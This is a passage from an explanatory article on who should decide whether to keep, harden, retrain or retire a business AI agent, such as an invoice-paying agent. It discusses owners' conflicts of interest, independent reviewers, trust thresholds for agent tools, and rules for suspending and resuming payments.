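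*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) takes a more gradual approach to trusting agents' tools. By default, a tool needs a score of 80 to become trusted and loses that trust below 20, and operators can set stricter thresholds for safety-critical work. Each event can move a tool by only one status, however far its score falls. This limit prevents overreaction to one bad reading, but it would be too slow for a tool that had just sent money to a fraudster.

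### Who decides?

The agent's owner usually knows most about it but may also gain from keeping it. Suppose the head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent, and her bonus depends on the savings she promised when the manufacturer bought it. She could get the answer she wants without falsifying anything, by estimating the loss from a serious incident at €10,000 instead of €50,000. Keeping the agent unchanged is then worth €129,600, while both retraining and hardening it is worth only €98,800.

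The Federal Reserve addresses this conflict in its guidance on bank models, which excludes agents. It warns that the group that develops a model and the group that checks it may have different incentives, and recommends clear responsibilities for each. More specific advice may follow, since American regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use agentic AI, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

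Reviewers also need enough authority to force a change. If an internal auditor at the manufacturer can only write a report, the manufacturer could reject its advice, just as the agency responsible for New York City's MyCity chatbot didn't accept the city auditors' advice.

The manufacturer can divide responsibility for the decision. The owner supplies the success rate and costs because she has the data. The finance director sets the loss per incident and the limit on fraudulent payments before anyone sees the results. Any clerk or IT administrator can suspend payments after a serious incident, but someone other than the owner has to approve resuming them. The finance director chooses between hardening, retraining and retirement, and records the owner's objections.

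Kang and Wang's registry divides authority in a similar way. Software can demote an agent automatically, but a person has to approve its promotion to live work. This is a sensible default when a wrongful suspension wastes a few hours of clerks' time. It would be dangerous for an agent that helps to run a hospital or a power grid, where stopping suddenly could do more harm than continuing.

An independent reviewer can also be biased. An auditor may get the blame if the agent pays a fraudster but no credit if it saves €80,000, and so may prefer to retire it. The manufacturer can reduce this bias by requiring the same evidence for every option, including how many forged invoices the clerks paid before the agent was deployed.

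In a small company, the owner, the reviewer and the budget holder may be the same person. That person can still write down the inputs and the limit before looking at the results, and ask an outside accountant to check both once a year. If the loss per incident later falls from €50,000 to €10,000, the accountant can ask what changed.
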